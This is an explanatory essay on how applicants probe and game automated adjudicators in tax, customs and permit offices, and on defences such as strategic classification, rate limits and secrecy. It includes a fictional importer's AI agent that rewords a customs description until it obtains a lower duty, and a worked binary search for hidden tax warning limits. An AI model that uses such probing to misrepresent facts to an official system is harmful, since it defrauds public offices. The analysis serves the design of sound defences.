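# How automated adjudicators should decide when applicants probe and game them

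## What automated adjudicators decide and how applicants probe them

An automated adjudicator is a computer system that approves or refuses applications under stated rules, or does part of this work for an official. Tax offices, customs services and building departments are adopting such systems because they receive more paperwork than their staff can read closely. An applicant who can reword and resubmit after each answer can search for a version that passes. Officials have always faced some of this, but applicants now have AI too, and language models, the programs that let chatbots read and write text, make the search much easier.

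Suppose a company imports tool sets, each in a moulded plastic case. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which collects American import duties, ruled on a similar product in January 2012. That case was orange, with a fitted space for each item in an eight-piece set, and *cbp rulings past 2012*, a public dataset of the agency's rulings, lists it under a tariff code for cases and containers. Suppose also that a code for general plastic goods carries a lower duty, and that an AI system at customs reads each description and immediately assigns a category. The importer uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. The agent describes the product as a fitted case and gets the higher duty. It rewrites the description to put the material first, then leaves out the fitting, then presents the case as a component of the set. On the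 eleventh try, the customs system accepts the lower-duty category, although the case itself hasn't changed.

The episode is fictional, though importers can already buy agents of roughly this type. Flexport (2026), a logistics company, announced several in February, including one that checks a business's past customs filings for mistakes. The story's customs system, which answers instantly and makes the final decision, is less realistic. Official accounts from 2026 describe AI with narrower jobs.

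### Warning, sorting, recommending, deciding

Permit offices usually use automated tools to warn applicants about problems. On 27 August 2026 the City of Toronto (2026) launched a one-year pilot of a tool that checks the documents for small residential projects, such as decks, garages and houses of up to two units, before the owner formally applies. It looks for missing plans, inconsistent information and possible breaches of zoning rules or the Ontario Building Code. The tool does not approve applications, and city staff review each one in full whether or not the owner ran the check. Kingston, also in Ontario, chose a different product and a start date of 31 August. According to the City of Kingston's *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes*, the main aim is to show applicants what to add or update.

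Tax and customs offices mostly use AI to sort. In *Speech to The AI Summit Australia*, Watson (2026), the Australian Taxation Office's chief data officer, explained that when people submit receipts, invoices and bank statements to support their deductions, AI groups the papers and highlights anomalies. It "does not make the decision", which stays with a case officer who applies the law. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) describes a "Detective Border", still in development, in which software would compare a shipment's declared origin, route and contents with expected patterns and direct American border officers to the most likely offenders.

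Sorting files can affect applicants almost as much as deciding them, though the law treats sorting as much milder. Where an office has too few people to read every file, an unflagged file may go through unread, so knowing how to avoid a flag is nearly as useful as knowing how to win approval.

A system that recommends goes one step further and drafts an answer for an official to adopt or reject. The less the official checks the draft, the closer the system comes to deciding, and an official with no time to disagree has in effect handed over the decision. Officials are under pressure to check less. PlanAssist, which Google DeepMind developed with the UK government, handles routine planning checks, and Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, put the reduction in assessment time for householder applications at up to 58%. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the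 AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported in October that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts.

Clear cases of AI deciding are harder to find in tax, customs and permits. The nearest example is in unemployment claims, where the Kansas Department of Labor leaves "auto-adjudication" to machines so that its staff can take the cases that need judgement, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). This is a second-hand trade-press account, and it does not establish how many claims the machines settle alone. The overall trend is less doubtful. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), officials from several governments, writing in a personal capacity as the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, see public-sector AI moving from tools that support decisions to systems that act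 with more autonomy, and think the capabilities are advancing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

### Attempt, feedback, revision

An attempt is any submission, resubmission or follow-up message that receives an answer. Feedback is the information the applicant gets from the answer, which may be a bare yes or no, a score, a warning, an error code or a page of reasons. Probing means making repeated attempts in order to learn what the adjudicator will approve, using the feedback from each attempt to revise the next.

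Toronto's tool shows the whole loop, although it only warns. The owner uploads plans and forms, and the software labels the results "likely compliant", "needs attention" or "not compliant". The instructions in the City of Toronto's *Building Permit Application Pre-Check* give the owner three ways to reply to an item that needs attention: show the software where the plans already cover the point, upload a corrected file to be checked again, or argue that the rule is irrelevant to the project. Such an argument is an unverified claim, meaning a statement by the applicant that no record or third party has confirmed. The instructions set no limit on the number of rounds. At the end, the owner gets a report and an ID number and submits both to the city with the formal application.

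The city built this to help people, and it probably does. Repeated attempts were normal before the software. Plans in Honolulu, which opened the same product (CivCheck) to the public in December 2025, used to go through 3.4 review cycles on average. The average was 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the vendor's figures in the City and County of Honolulu's *City earns national AI 50 award for innovative permit review technology*. The vendor has an interest in that number, which also seems to count only the cycles that officials see. Some of the missing rounds may simply have moved to the software, where applicants can run them faster and unobserved. Australia's online tax return also warns people while they fill it in, and how they respond is part of the evidence on whether applicants search.

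Customs feedback is slower and less clear. CBP often releases goods before it finds a problem with them. According to the White House document, it identified post-release discrepancies in 323,677 shipments in the 526 days after the January 2025 inauguration, up from 93,744 in the 526 days before. Either more evasion or more checking could explain the rise. An importer whose entry goes through learns only that nobody has objected yet, so the instant feedback loop in the tool-case story is, for now, harder to carry out in practice.

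### Four kinds of revision

Suppose that a permit checker flags a garden suite, a small second home behind the main house, because the drawing puts its rear wall half a metre from the lot line and the rule asks for a metre and a half. The owner can come back with a passing application in four ways:

- Correct a mistake. The wall was always going to stand a metre and a half away, and someone typed the wrong figure.
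- Improve the project. The owner redesigns the building and moves the wall.
- Reword the same facts. The wall stays put, and the application now describes the building as some other kind of structure, one with a looser rule.
- Invent facts. The wall stays put, and the drawing now gives its distance as a metre and a half.

Applicants can submit identical drawings whether they corrected an error, improved the design or invented a figure. An adjudicator that sees only the submitted file can't tell which they did, because the difference depends on the actual ground behind the house and what the owner intends to build. A more capable language model would not help much, because the missing information isn't in the text. Keeping the earlier version helps a little by showing that a number changed, but honest corrections change numbers too.

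Rewording an application raises a different problem. Both versions may contain all the relevant facts, and a careful enough reader would reach the same decision on each. If the adjudicator's decision changes, it lacks consistency. A consistent adjudicator gives applications with the same relevant facts the same decision, whatever their wording, order or timing.

Applicants game an adjudicator when they change what they submit so that it passes, without changing whether they qualify. Inventing facts is clearly gaming, but rewording is harder to judge because it also has an innocent use. An applicant who qualifies but whose first description was unclear needs a second try to overcome a wrongful denial, which is the refusal of an application that the rules would approve if applied to the true facts. An adjudicator that treats every new wording as an attack will refuse that applicant again.

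The same four revisions turn up in customs, for much larger sums. A manufacturer facing high American tariffs on Chinese goods can move its production to a country with a lower tariff, which changes where the goods come from. It can also send finished Chinese goods through that country and relabel them, which changes only the paperwork. Light assembly in that country falls between the two, and it is a close call because the written rules do not clearly decide it either way. According to the White House document, the standards for country of origin rest on case law and are applied inconsistently.

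The illegal share of the rerouted trade is unclear, according to Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026). The White House collected five estimates, which range from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year, partly because they use different definitions. The office that collected them is campaigning against the practice, but it acknowledges that part of the shift reflects real changes in production. Since analysts with national trade data disagree about the total by a factor of more than seven, a system that reads one declaration at a time will struggle to tell whether production has moved or the goods have only been relabeled.

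### The arithmetic of trying again

A wrongful approval is the approval of an application that the rules, applied to the true facts, would refuse. Take an application that does not qualify, and suppose that each attempt has the same chance p of a wrongful approval, independently of all the others. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one approval in k attempts is therefore

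1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 2%, an unqualified applicant has an 18% chance of being wrongly approved at least once in ten attempts and a 64% chance in fifty. Given a thousand unqualified applicants, the same software would wrongly approve about 20 if each tried once and about 183 if each tried ten times. To hold the chance of a wrongful approval to 5% over fifty attempts, p would have to fall to about 0.1%, a twentieth of its original value.

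All of this leans on independence, which may well fail, and in either direction.

Errors can cluster in particular applications. Suppose 4% of unqualified applications touch a weak spot where half of all attempts succeed, while the other 96% never pass, however they are worded. A single attempt still succeeds 2% of the time on average, but ten attempts raise the total only to about 4%, because the vulnerable applications usually get through within a few attempts and the rest never do. Whenever p varies between applications, the average success rate after several attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average p.

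Feedback has the opposite effect, because an applicant who learns from each refusal makes a better next attempt, which raises p. If p starts at 2% and gains one percentage point per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 49%, compared with the 18% the formula gives for a constant 2%.

An office cannot tell from an ordinary accuracy test which of these situations it faces. When the City of Seattle evaluated CivCheck in 2025, the vendor's employees loaded past permit applications and at least 14 city employees checked the results. Testing on past files is a sensible way to learn how often the software errs on a first attempt, which is p at k = 1. But the people who drew up those plans had never seen the software's answers and had no reason to probe it. In live use, applicants would load their own plans and read the results themselves.

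### Cheap attempts and pooled lessons

Suppose approval is worth $5,000 to an applicant who does not qualify, and p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 2%. Another attempt is then worth $100 on average. An applicant who pays a consultant $300 for each rewrite will stop. An applicant whose language model produces the rewrite for a few cents has good reason to continue, unless something else deters them, such as the risk of a fine. Manipulation cost is the money, effort or risk involved in changing a submitted feature without changing the underlying fact. Language models reduce the money and effort. In the time a person needs to read a refusal letter, they can identify the item that probably caused the refusal and draft a dozen alternatives. The risk stays the same, or perhaps falls if the applicant can blame the software. A dataset of AI-driven surges in government requests, discussed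 with the case for limiting answers, gives some idea of the volume.

The obvious defence is a rate limit, a cap on how many attempts one applicant may make in a period. With p at 2%, at least one of three attempts succeeds just under 6% of the time, which might be tolerable. But applicants rarely learn alone. A tax preparer, a customs broker or a software firm may file for thousands of clients, and it learns something from each client's answer that it can use in the next client's application. A thousand clients with one attempt each give the firm a thousand rounds of feedback, and none of them comes near the limit. Much of this is the ordinary expertise that clients pay a broker for. A firm could also train a model on the free dataset of CBP rulings, which pairs product descriptions with tariff codes, to predict which wording goes with which code before filing anything.

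Pooling does leave traces. Watson recalled that the Australian tax office found unregistered preparers by looking for similar deduction patterns and shared devices across thousands of returns. Any single return proved very little, so an adjudicator that handles each application in isolation misses that evidence.

Governments can also restrict who gives the advice. In January 2026 CBP ruled on an unlicensed company whose online platform suggested tariff codes to importers. According to Diaz and Pirson (2026) in *Even AI Needs a License*, the ruling allows such a company's AI tool to suggest a code of up to six digits, but suggesting a more specific one generally requires a customs broker's licence if the code may be used in a customs entry. American duty rates depend on the longer codes, so the ruling generally reserves the most valuable suggestions for licensed brokers. It does less to prevent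 pooling, since licensed brokers have many clients too.

### Five views of how to respond

One approach draws on strategic classification, the theory of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and change their features, with some effort or expense, to pass. It would design every rule on the assumption that applicants will game it. Another approach would make it harder for applicants to find out what passes by giving them fewer answers and less information in each. A more legal-minded approach would have the adjudicator stand by its earlier answers, so that applicants gain nothing by rewording the same facts. An even stricter approach would base approval only on facts that a record or a third party has confirmed, however well the applicant writes. Others put recourse first, meaning a refused applicant's ability to learn what would change the decision and to act on it. They would let people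 ask, revise and reapply even though some will abuse the chance.

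## The case for writing rules that expect gaming

An office that expects gaming can allow for it before anyone applies. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the founding paper of the theory, starts with a school that wants to pick promising pupils. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so the school could count books. Parents who learned of this could buy books and leave them unread, and the count would then be of little use to the school. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from who gets in. They propose that the school predict how families will respond to each possible rule, then publish the one that sorts children best after the families have responded.

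### The applicant's best response

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a Jury, who publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who responds to it. Translated to adjudication, the symbols are:

- x is the application that describes the applicant truthfully, and x′ is the one the applicant submits.
- h(x) is the right answer. It equals +1 if the applicant qualifies and −1 otherwise.
- f is the published rule. f(x′) equals +1 if the adjudicator approves x′ and −1 if it refuses.
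- c(x, x′) is the manipulation cost of submitting x′ when the truth is x. It is never negative, and submitting the truth costs nothing.

The applicant submits the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Approval changes f from −1 to +1, so it is worth 2 units. An applicant whose true features already pass submits them unchanged. An applicant whose true features fail looks for the cheapest version that passes and submits it if it costs less than 2 units. If it costs exactly 2, the applicant gains nothing by changing the features, and we assume they submit the true ones. If approval is worth $5,000, each unit is $2,500.

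The adjudicator's goal is f(x′) = h(x) for as many applicants as possible. Because the right answer depends on the original facts, the basic model counts every change as gaming, even when an owner really moves the wall. It also assumes that applicants know f exactly and that both sides know c.

### Raising the bar from 50 to 52

Suppose that applicants with a true score of 50 or more qualify, that approval is worth 2 to each applicant, and that each faked point costs 0.9. Faking two points costs 1.8 and faking three costs 2.7, so applicants will fake up to two points to get approved but never three. (If each point cost exactly 1, an applicant at 50 would only break even by reaching 52 and would not do it.) The office can set the passing score at 50, the legal threshold, or at 52.

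| True score | Qualifies? | Bar at 50 | Bar at 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | No | Refused | Refused |
| 48 | No | Pays for two points, wrongly approved | Refused |
| 49 | No | Pays for one point, wrongly approved | Refused |
| 50 | Yes | Approved | Pays for two points, approved |
| 51 | Yes | Approved | Pays for one point, approved |
| 52 | Yes | Approved | Approved |

The higher bar sorts everyone correctly, but it makes some qualified applicants pay to raise their scores. At $2,250 a point, someone with a true score of 50 spends $4,500 to win an approval worth $5,000. The office can't exempt these people, because if it approved a submitted score of 50, applicants with true scores of 48 and 49 would submit that score too. If there are equal numbers of applicants at each true score, total spending on gaming is the same under both bars, but under the higher bar qualified applicants spend the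 money instead of unqualified ones.

The result also depends on qualified applicants being willing and able to game. Someone with a true 50 who won't pad an application, or doesn't know how, is wrongly denied. This is one reason others put recourse first.

Many offices cannot raise their thresholds to offset gaming. If the building rules require 1.5 metres between wall and lot line, a permit office cannot demand 1.7 metres in case owners overstate the distance in their drawings. Strategic classification fits risk scores better, because the office itself decides which files get a closer look. Where a statute sets the threshold, the office can still choose which evidence to count and how hard to check it, and strategic classification is useful mostly for making that choice.

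### Why the adjudicator moves first

Economists call this kind of game a Stackelberg competition, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Commitment helps the office here, as an example without it shows. There are 100 applicants at each true score, and the office starts with a bar of 50. Later it learns who really qualified and refits the bar to the submissions it received.

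Of the 300 people who submitted a 50, 200 did not qualify, so the office moves the bar to 51. In the next round 300 people submit a 51, with true scores of 49, 50 and 51, and two-thirds of them qualify. A bar of 52 would have produced no mistakes, because the qualified applicants would have raised their submitted scores to meet it. The office can't learn this from its files, which only record how people responded to the old bar. Based on those files, a bar of 52 appears to refuse 200 qualified people to keep out 100 unqualified ones, so the office stays at 51 and wrongly approves 100 people in every round.

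### Easy costs and hard costs

Finding the best rule is fairly easy when costs are what Hardt and colleagues call separable:

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

Here c₁(x) is the value of the applicant's starting point and c₂(x′) is the price of the version they want to submit. The applicant pays the difference, c₂(x′) − c₁(x), or nothing if it is negative. For example, a family with 50 books that wants to show 100 pays for the extra 50.

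When costs are separable, the office needs to consider only how hard a submission x′ is to produce, measured by c₂(x′). If two versions are equally hard to produce, any applicant who can produce one can produce the other, so refusing one while approving the other keeps nobody out. The office can therefore do no better than to set a single threshold s and approve whenever c₂(x′) ≥ s. To choose s, it takes past applications whose correct outcomes it knows and picks the threshold that would produce the fewest mistakes if every applicant who could meet it did so.

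Hardt and colleagues also prove how many past applications are enough. Let m be their number, let ε be the accuracy the office is prepared to lose, and let δ be the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. If

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8

then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule comes within ε of the best accuracy that any published rule could achieve against the same applicants. For ten percentage points and 95% confidence, the condition calls for roughly 400,000 past applications. It is a worst-case guarantee, and a real office could probably manage with far fewer. A more serious limit is that the best achievable accuracy may itself be poor. If the things that are expensive to fake have little to do with who qualifies, the office gets a near-optimal rule that sorts people badly.

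Costs are often messier than this. One tariff description may be a short edit away from two others that are far apart from each other. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, even ones that behave like ordinary distances, getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time for every large case. This holds even if the office knows the right answer for every applicant. The problem is hard because everyone close enough to an approved version can switch to it, so the office can't judge versions one at a time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, in every case unless two classes of problem, P and PLS, are the same.

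I would not read too much into these proofs, because an office needs only a decent rule for its own applicants, not the best rule for every possible population.

A rule that accounts for gaming can beat one that ignores it, even if it relies on rough guesses about how hard gaming is. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly classed each feature as easy or fairly hard for a spammer to change. Their rule beat a standard classifier after a small amount of gaming, even when these guesses were well off. The gaming was simulated, though, so the test is better evidence about the method's tolerance for wrong guesses than about how spammers behave.

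### When rewording costs almost nothing

Language models push one manipulation cost towards zero. Suppose an application has two parts. One is v, a score for facts that are expensive to change, such as where a wall stands. The other is w, a score from 0 to 10 for how well the description reads. In old files w was informative, because careful applicants wrote better and also complied more often. A system trained on those files might approve when

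v + q·w ≥ s

where q is the weight on wording. Now let the price of rewording fall to zero. Anyone who needs a better w to pass can submit a 10, so an applicant passes whenever

v + 10q ≥ s, which is the same as v ≥ s − 10q

Once everyone can get a 10 for wording, wording no longer affects the decisions. The office would make the same decisions if it ignored w and set a bar of s − 10q on the facts alone, and applicants wouldn't have to rewrite anything. An office that keeps its old rule is worse off than before. With q = 1 and s = 57, an applicant with a v of 50 used to need a 7 for wording, but now a v of 47 is enough.

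Hardt and colleagues reach the same conclusion geometrically. When costs are linear, their robust rule weights each feature in proportion to the cost of changing it, so a feature that costs nothing to change gets no weight. The rule uses evidence about who qualifies only to set the threshold.

In practice, if only some applicants use a language model, w still varies, but it partly measures who has the tool. Words also convey facts, not just style. A customs system has to read "fitted plastic case" to know what the product is, so even if it gives no weight to phrasing, it still depends on the description.

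Typing a false fact takes no more effort than typing a synonym, but it carries a risk of punishment. Suppose an approval is worth $5,000, and an applicant caught lying loses it and pays a $20,000 fine. Lying pays on average unless the office catches at least one false claim in five. Checking claims therefore makes lying less profitable, and those who would decide only on verified facts would check every claim they rely on.

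### Learning what applicants will pay

An office rarely knows c in advance, but in a simple case it can learn quickly from its mistakes. Suppose the qualifying score is again 50 and all applicants can raise their scores by the same whole number of points, from 0 to 15. The office starts with a bar of 57, near the middle of the range. If it discovers a wrongful approval, it knows applicants can gain more than seven points, so it raises the bar to the middle of the remaining range. If it discovers a wrongful denial, it knows they can gain fewer than seven, so it lowers the bar in the same way. Each mistake removes at least half of the possibilities. With N possible values, the office makes at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down, however many people apply. Here N is 16, so it makes at most four.

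That bound holds only if every mistake is discovered, and customs officers may never hear about most of theirs. It also assumes that applicants care only about their own case. A broker with thousands of clients could submit a few qualified clients' applications without polishing them, let the office refuse them and then appeal. The office would conclude that applicants can't do much to improve their applications, and it would lower the standard for everyone else.

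A common approach in industry is to keep refitting the rule to recent data. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a case where this fails, with 10,000 people and three behaviours, the most informative of which is also the easiest to fake. A standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 in use. Refitting brought the error down to 1,491, then back up to 4,215, then down to 1,488, as the rule alternated between relying on the fakeable behaviour and ignoring it. It was still alternating after a thousand rounds. A rule designed to account for gaming had an error of about 7 both in training and in use. The researchers chose the simulation's settings to show how large the damage can be, and in other cases refitting does settle down.

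Anticipating gaming seems to help even when the cost estimates are wrong. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, reports a similar simulation in which the robust rule had an error of 1.9 with the right costs. When the researchers doubled the estimated costs and ignored the links between behaviours, the error rose to 10.8, still far below the standard rule's 3,961.

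### The Kenyan phone experiment

Björkegren and colleagues then tried the method on real people, in what they believe was the first field test of its kind. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated digital lenders, which set credit limits from such data. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the researchers paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

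The experiment had three kinds of week, which participants received by random assignment once the control weeks had begun:

- In control weeks, people received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour.
- In simple weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. How far people changed it revealed the manipulation cost.
- In complex weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had some trait, such as a high income.

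In the simple weeks, some behaviours were much easier to change than others. The number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during the working day. In complex weeks, the researchers randomly assigned either a standard rule or one that allowed for these differences, and they also randomised whether people saw the rule. Those who saw it got the payment formula in plain language, plus sliders that showed what they would earn for different behaviour, according to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

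The two income rules show the adjustment. The standard rule added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule lowered the weight on calls slightly, to 0.54 cents, and the weight on outgoing texts much more, to 0.11 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were a little harder to manipulate.

Across all the traits, publishing the standard rule raised its prediction error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The robust rule, when published, had an error of $4.13, which was 9.3% above the hidden standard rule's error and 11% below the published standard rule's. That 11% difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap between the two published rules was 5%, based on fewer than a hundred person-weeks per rule, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

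This evidence for the method is encouraging, but it comes from a setting very different from a permit office. The stakes were about $10 a week. Payments rose smoothly with the prediction, whereas a permit applicant gets a yes or a no. Even before anyone gamed the rules, phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so both rules predicted it poorly.

### How people actually respond

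The experiment also tests the assumption that applicants respond as well as they can. When people saw the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, though only 17% did so clearly enough to rule out chance. When they didn't see it, only 39% did, because people often guessed wrong about which behaviour the app rewarded. Björkegren and colleagues also found that people reacted less to penalties than to rewards, and that paying for one behaviour changed others. For example, paying for missed incoming calls increased how many texts people sent, perhaps because they were asking friends to ring them.

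The differences between people mattered most. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th. When the researchers left such unexplained differences out of their model, it predicted the rules' errors no better than a model in which nobody responded.

The raised-bar example leaves out differences in people's ability to fake their scores. Suppose there are still 100 applicants at each true score, but half of them gain four points and the other half gain none, so the average gain is still two. With a bar of 50, the office wrongly approves 200 people, the gainers with true scores from 46 to 49. With a bar of 52, it wrongly approves 100 gainers and wrongly refuses 100 qualified people who can't raise their scores. With a bar of 54, it wrongly refuses 200. The office makes 200 mistakes at every bar from 50 to 54, so raising the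 bar within that range only replaces wrongful approvals with wrongful denials. The office would do better to put less weight on a score when people differ so much in their ability to fake it.

Language models could increase or reduce these differences. In the earlier version of the study, Björkegren and colleagues describe using focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour, then discussing them with participants at sign-up to imitate what people would discover over time. A chatbot can offer similar coaching to anyone who asks. If everyone asks, applicants will behave more like the theory's perfect gamers and differ less from one another, which makes a robust rule easier to design. But the gap between applicants will grow if only some of them ask.

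Measuring the costs of manipulation by experiment is slow, and a tax office can't easily pay people to manipulate their returns. Asking people to estimate those costs is cheaper but less accurate. When Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments, the costs implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules built on these guesses improved results substantially for one trait and made almost no difference for another.

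### Costs that move when the rule moves

A cost estimate can also go out of date because the rule based on it changes applicants' costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

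The same could happen to the bar of 52. Suppose the bar creates a market for padding scores, and competition halves the price from 0.9 to 0.45 a point. Four points now cost 1.8, so applicants at 48 and 49 can reach 52 again, and the office has to raise the bar to 54.

Alhanouti and colleagues model a decision-maker who chooses a rule this year knowing that it will affect how hard gaming is next year, but not exactly how. In their numerical experiments, some of which use college admissions data, a rule that takes this into account gives up some accuracy in the first year and gains more in the second. Part of the gain comes from making later gaming harder. The model assumes that the decision-maker knows exactly how hard gaming is this year and learns how hard it will be next year before choosing the next rule. An office facing a new AI tool every few months would struggle to meet either condition.

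### Detecting AI-written text

If AI has made good wording free, an office might try to make it expensive again by penalising text that looks AI-written. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, use strategic classification to study how writers would respond. In their model a writer chooses what share α of the work to give to a language model, then edits the draft m into a final text z. The writer maximises

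Q(z) − β·1[z₁ > ν] − γ(1 − α) − C(m, z)

Q(z) is the quality of the text. z₁ is the trait the detector looks for, perhaps the frequency of typical AI phrases, and the writer incurs a penalty β if z₁ exceeds the threshold ν. γ is the extra cost of writing everything by hand instead of leaving it all to the model, and C(m, z) is the cost of editing.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a detector can lead some writers to use AI more. In a simplified example, a writer either writes everything by hand or lets AI write everything. Without stilted phrases, the handwritten text would be worth 10 to the writer and the AI text would be worth 14, including the effort saved. Stilted phrases reduce the value of the handwritten text by 2 and the AI text by 7, leaving 8 and 7, so the writer works by hand.

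Now suppose a detector would flag both texts, with a penalty of 5. Removing the phrases lowers the value of the handwritten text by 4 and of the AI text by 7.5. The handwritten text is then worth 6 and the AI text 6.5, so the writer switches to AI. Both drafts need cleaning anyway, and removing the AI draft's extra phrases lowers its value by less than their effect on quality used to.

Detectors can also lower quality by driving people away from AI where it would have improved their work. The effect on the detected trait is simpler. In the model, the trait increases when people get access to AI and decreases when a detector is introduced. Jagadeesan and colleagues find the same rise and fall in the words used in research abstracts, which fits the idea that writers drop phrases once readers start to associate them with AI. The proofs show that the perverse effects on AI use and quality can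 occur, but not how common they are.

A more basic objection is that an adjudicator may not need to know who wrote the text. A teacher may have good reason to care who wrote an essay, but whether AI wrote a customs description has little bearing on the right tariff code, which depends on what is in the box. The telltale phrases are as easy to change as any other wording. Detectors can also misclassify text by people who are not native English speakers. A detector might flag an importer who described the tool case honestly in stiff English, and pass the agent's eleventh version because someone had told the agent which phrases to avoid.

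## The case for giving applicants fewer and less informative answers

Even if an office can't make good wording harder to produce, it can make it harder for applicants to find out which wording passes. If customs had stopped answering after the second try, the importer's agent in the tool-case story would probably have had to accept the higher duty.

An office can limit what applicants learn by using secrecy to reveal less in each answer or a rate limit to give fewer answers.

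### Finding a hidden limit by halving

Suppose an online tax return warns people while they fill it in, as Australia's does, and a warning appears whenever a certain deduction exceeds a hidden limit. The limit is $2,900, but the applicant knows only that it is between $0 and $8,000. The applicant tries the middle of that range, sees whether a warning appears, and then tries the middle of what remains.

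| Attempt | Amount entered | Warning? | Range left for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | Yes | $0 to $4,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | No | $2,000 to $4,000 |
| 3 | $3,000 | Yes | $2,000 to $3,000 |
| 4 | $2,500 | No | $2,500 to $3,000 |
| 5 | $2,750 | No | $2,750 to $3,000 |
| 6 | $2,875 | No | $2,875 to $3,000 |
| 7 | $2,937.50 | Yes | $2,875 to $2,937.50 |

After seven yes-or-no answers, the applicant knows the limit to within $62.50 and can claim $2,875 without a warning, whatever the receipts add up to. In general, k answers shrink a range of width R to R/2^k, so three answers would narrow the limit only to within $1,000.

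More informative answers make the search shorter. If the first warning read "$1,100 over the limit", one attempt would be enough. Now suppose the return has ten deductions, each with its own hidden limit. If the form shows a single warning for the whole return, the applicant has to test the deductions one at a time, with the other nine set to zero, which takes 70 attempts. If the form marks each deduction separately, the applicant can halve all ten ranges at once and finish in seven.

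The timing of answers also matters, because halving works only if the applicant can use each answer to choose the next attempt. If the office collects seven attempts and answers them together, the applicant's best choice is to enter $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $7,000. That leaves a range of $1,000, the same as three answers given one at a time. An office that replies in weekly batches therefore reveals much less than one that replies instantly, even if it answers just as many attempts.

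### Secrecy in law

Section 6103 of the US Internal Revenue Code lets the tax authority withhold the standards it uses to select returns for audit, and the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. The tax rules themselves are public. An honest taxpayer has little use for the audit standards, but a dishonest one who knew them could keep every false deduction just below the level that would trigger an audit. Secrecy is much easier to defend for a rule about whom to check than for a rule about who qualifies.

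The Dutch government made a similar argument in defending its System Risk Indication (SyRI), which linked records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model and indicators secret, partly because people could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life. A main reason was that outsiders had no adequate way to check how the system worked.

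HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, tried to keep secret even whether it used AI on claims for research and development tax credits. When Thomas Elsbury, a tax adviser, asked about its use of AI on these claims, it refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. In *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025), a tribunal ordered it to confirm or deny, because the public interest in transparency outweighed a risk to tax collection that nobody had shown to be serious. Disclosing whether an office uses AI reveals far less than disclosing which claims its AI will pass.

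Neither decision rules out hiding a particular threshold. An office will find it easier to defend itself in court if the public knows the system exists and an independent party can inspect it. Duties to give reasons, which belong with the case for recourse, restrict secrecy further.

A scoring formula may not stay secret even when the law allows it to be. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, keeps its formula private, but a crowdsourced project collected people's data to reverse-engineer it.

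### Hiding a raised bar

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask what happens to accuracy when applicants have to guess the rule. They call the result the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the real rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess. The first term is the share of applicants the office misjudges when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is the share it misjudges when they know the rule. A positive difference means the office makes more mistakes when it keeps the rule secret.

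The earlier example of bars at 50 and 52 shows that the effect can be positive or negative. In that example, applicants with a true score of 50 or more qualify, and anyone will fake up to two points to pass.

| Actual bar | Applicants know the bar | They guess one point too low | They guess one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 and 49 wrongly approved | No mistakes | 49 wrongly approved |
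| 52 | No mistakes | 50 and 51 wrongly denied | 50 wrongly denied |

Secrecy helps the office with the bar of 50, because most of the people it confuses are trying to cheat. But it hurts the office that raised its bar to 52 to allow for gaming, because the higher bar works only if qualified applicants know how much they need to raise their scores. Raising the bar and hiding it are each sensible defences alone, but they work badly together.

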